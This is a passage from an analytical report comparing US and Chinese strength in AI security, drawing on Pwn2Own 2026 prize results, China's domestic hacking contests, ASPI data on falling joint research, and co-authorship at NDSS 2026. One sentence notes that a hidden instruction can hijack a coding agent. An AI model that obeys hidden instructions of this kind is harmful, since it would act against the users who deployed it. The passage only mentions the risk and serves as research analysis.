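| STARLabs SG | 25 | $242,500 |
| Out Of Bounds | 12.75 | $95,750 |

Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026) notes that DEVCORE, which won 39% of the prize money, is a Taiwanese group. Mainland Chinese teams used to win such contests, but their government has not let them enter freely since 2018. Ranking countries by these results would therefore place mainland China very low without showing that its teams are weak.

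The contest is also an imperfect test of AI security. Childs lists the AI targets on the first day of the 2026 event as databases for AI systems, coding agents, software for running models on one's own computer, and Nvidia products. Many flaws in such products are ordinary programming mistakes. Trend Micro (2026), whose research arm organises the contest, gives a 2025 example, a critical "use-after-free", in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Finding such a flaw doesn't require knowing how a model learns. Coding agents test AI security more directly, since an attacker may be able to hijack one with a hidden instruction. Pwn2Own therefore mainly measures conventional hacking skill applied to AI products, and Chinese teams have a strong record in conventional hacking.

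Contests inside China show that Chinese hackers kept their skills after the ban. In November 2019 they broke into the Chrome, Edge and Safari browsers at a domestic event, according to press coverage that Cary and Del Rosso cite. The security firm Qi An Xin runs an annual contest, the Bu Tian Cup. Since 2017 the government has also backed competitions for programs that find, exploit and repair flaws automatically, though these involve AI for cybersecurity more than AI security. The closest example of a contest on attacking machine learning systems is Alibaba's 2021 contest on altered images.

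China's domestic hacking contests show that many Chinese teams can break widely used products, but few foreign teams compete in them, so the results can't show which side would win. Before 2018, Pwn2Own and similar contests gave both sides the same targets, rules and deadline, and nothing has fully replaced that comparison.

### Joint research

Joint US–Chinese research peaked in 2019, according to an Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) analysis of more than seven million papers on 74 critical technologies. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* reports that American scientists were involved in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016, but only slightly more than a quarter in its latest data, which run to 2024. The United States is still China's largest research partner.

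ASPI also measures the intensity of collaboration, to allow for growth in the number of papers:

I = C ÷ √(R₁ × R₂)

One measure of US–Chinese collaboration uses the amount of joint work and each country's total research output. Joint work counts for less when authors from other countries take part. By this measure, collaboration is gradually returning to its 2005 level.

Collaboration intensity (I) can fall even if no scientists stop working together. ASPI's figures imply that China's yearly output grew about fifteenfold between 2005 and 2024, since total output grew fivefold and China's share rose from 13% to nearly 40%. Even if American output had not grown, joint work would have had to grow almost fourfold to keep I constant. China's expansion therefore accounts for part of the decline in intensity, but the fall after 2019 comes from a drop in joint work itself.

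ASPI links that drop to American policy, especially the Justice Department's China Initiative, which prosecuted academics for hiding ties to Chinese institutions. The pandemic began soon after the peak and probably contributed as well. Other governments have cut the money for joint projects:

| Funder | Peak support for projects with China | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Research Council | A$90 million (2019) | A$33 million (2024) |
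| UK Research and Innovation | £112 million (2016) | £0.4 million (2022) |

China has turned to other partners. Between 2005 and 2024, Saudi Arabia rose from 46th to eighth among countries ranked by how intensely they collaborate with China.

None of this is specific to AI security, and the field may be less divided than technology in general. Among the 43 AI security papers at the NDSS conference for 2026, five had authors in both the United States and mainland China. Min and colleagues' figures for AI papers from 2017 to 2021 allow a comparison:

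| | American papers with a Chinese co-author | Chinese papers with an American co-author |
|---|---|---|
| All AI, 2017–2021 | 29% | 21% |
| AI security at NDSS 2026 | 38% | 21% |

The five papers show no sign that collaboration in AI security has collapsed, but they are too few to show that it has held steady, and one researcher with posts in both countries is enough for a paper to count as international.

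However, political pressure against collaboration is growing on both sides. In December 2025 the Human Rights Foundation criticised MIT, Stanford and Oxford for working with Chinese laboratories that it links to state surveillance, in *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs*. The underlying study found that two such laboratories had published almost 3,000 papers with overseas co-authors since 2020, according to NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs*. The foundation campaigns against authoritarian governments, and the total covers all kinds of AI work. China urged a boycott of a leading American AI conference in March 2026 over a sanctions-related ban, the South China Morning Post reported.

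### Does separation widen the gap or hide it?

As collaboration fell, papers by Chinese authors without foreign partners rose to about the world average in citation impact by 2025, although Chinese researchers supplied many of those citations. People who expect separation to widen the gap argue that Chinese groups lose ideas, training and partners when joint work ends, but this rise suggests that has not been the main effect. ASPI worries instead that Western countries will cut themselves off from new centres of research.

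The case that skill is hidden rather than missing is much stronger for hacking. Neither the travel ban nor the reporting rule removed anyone's ability to find flaws, and the domestic contests continued, but foreigners now see fewer of the results. By contrast, the gap in access to closed American models is real, because Chinese researchers who can't examine them learn less about the best defences.

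Information about published work also flows mostly toward China. According to The Cognitive Revolution, a large Chinese technology company runs an AI agent that reads American debate about AI safety every day and writes a report on it. Labenz could find no English-language coverage of the opening of Tsinghua's safety hub. Some direct contact continues. A delegation from Concordia AI briefed technical staff at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026, according to Maxwell (2026), *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*.

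At an event around the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Labenz saw a Chinese team present a way to confine dangerous skills to particular parts of a model, which an operator could switch off or remove. AE Studio, an American company, had developed a similar method with Anthropic. The American work is public, but Labenz searched in English and Chinese and found no paper on the Chinese work. Someone comparing publications would therefore credit the idea only to the United States.
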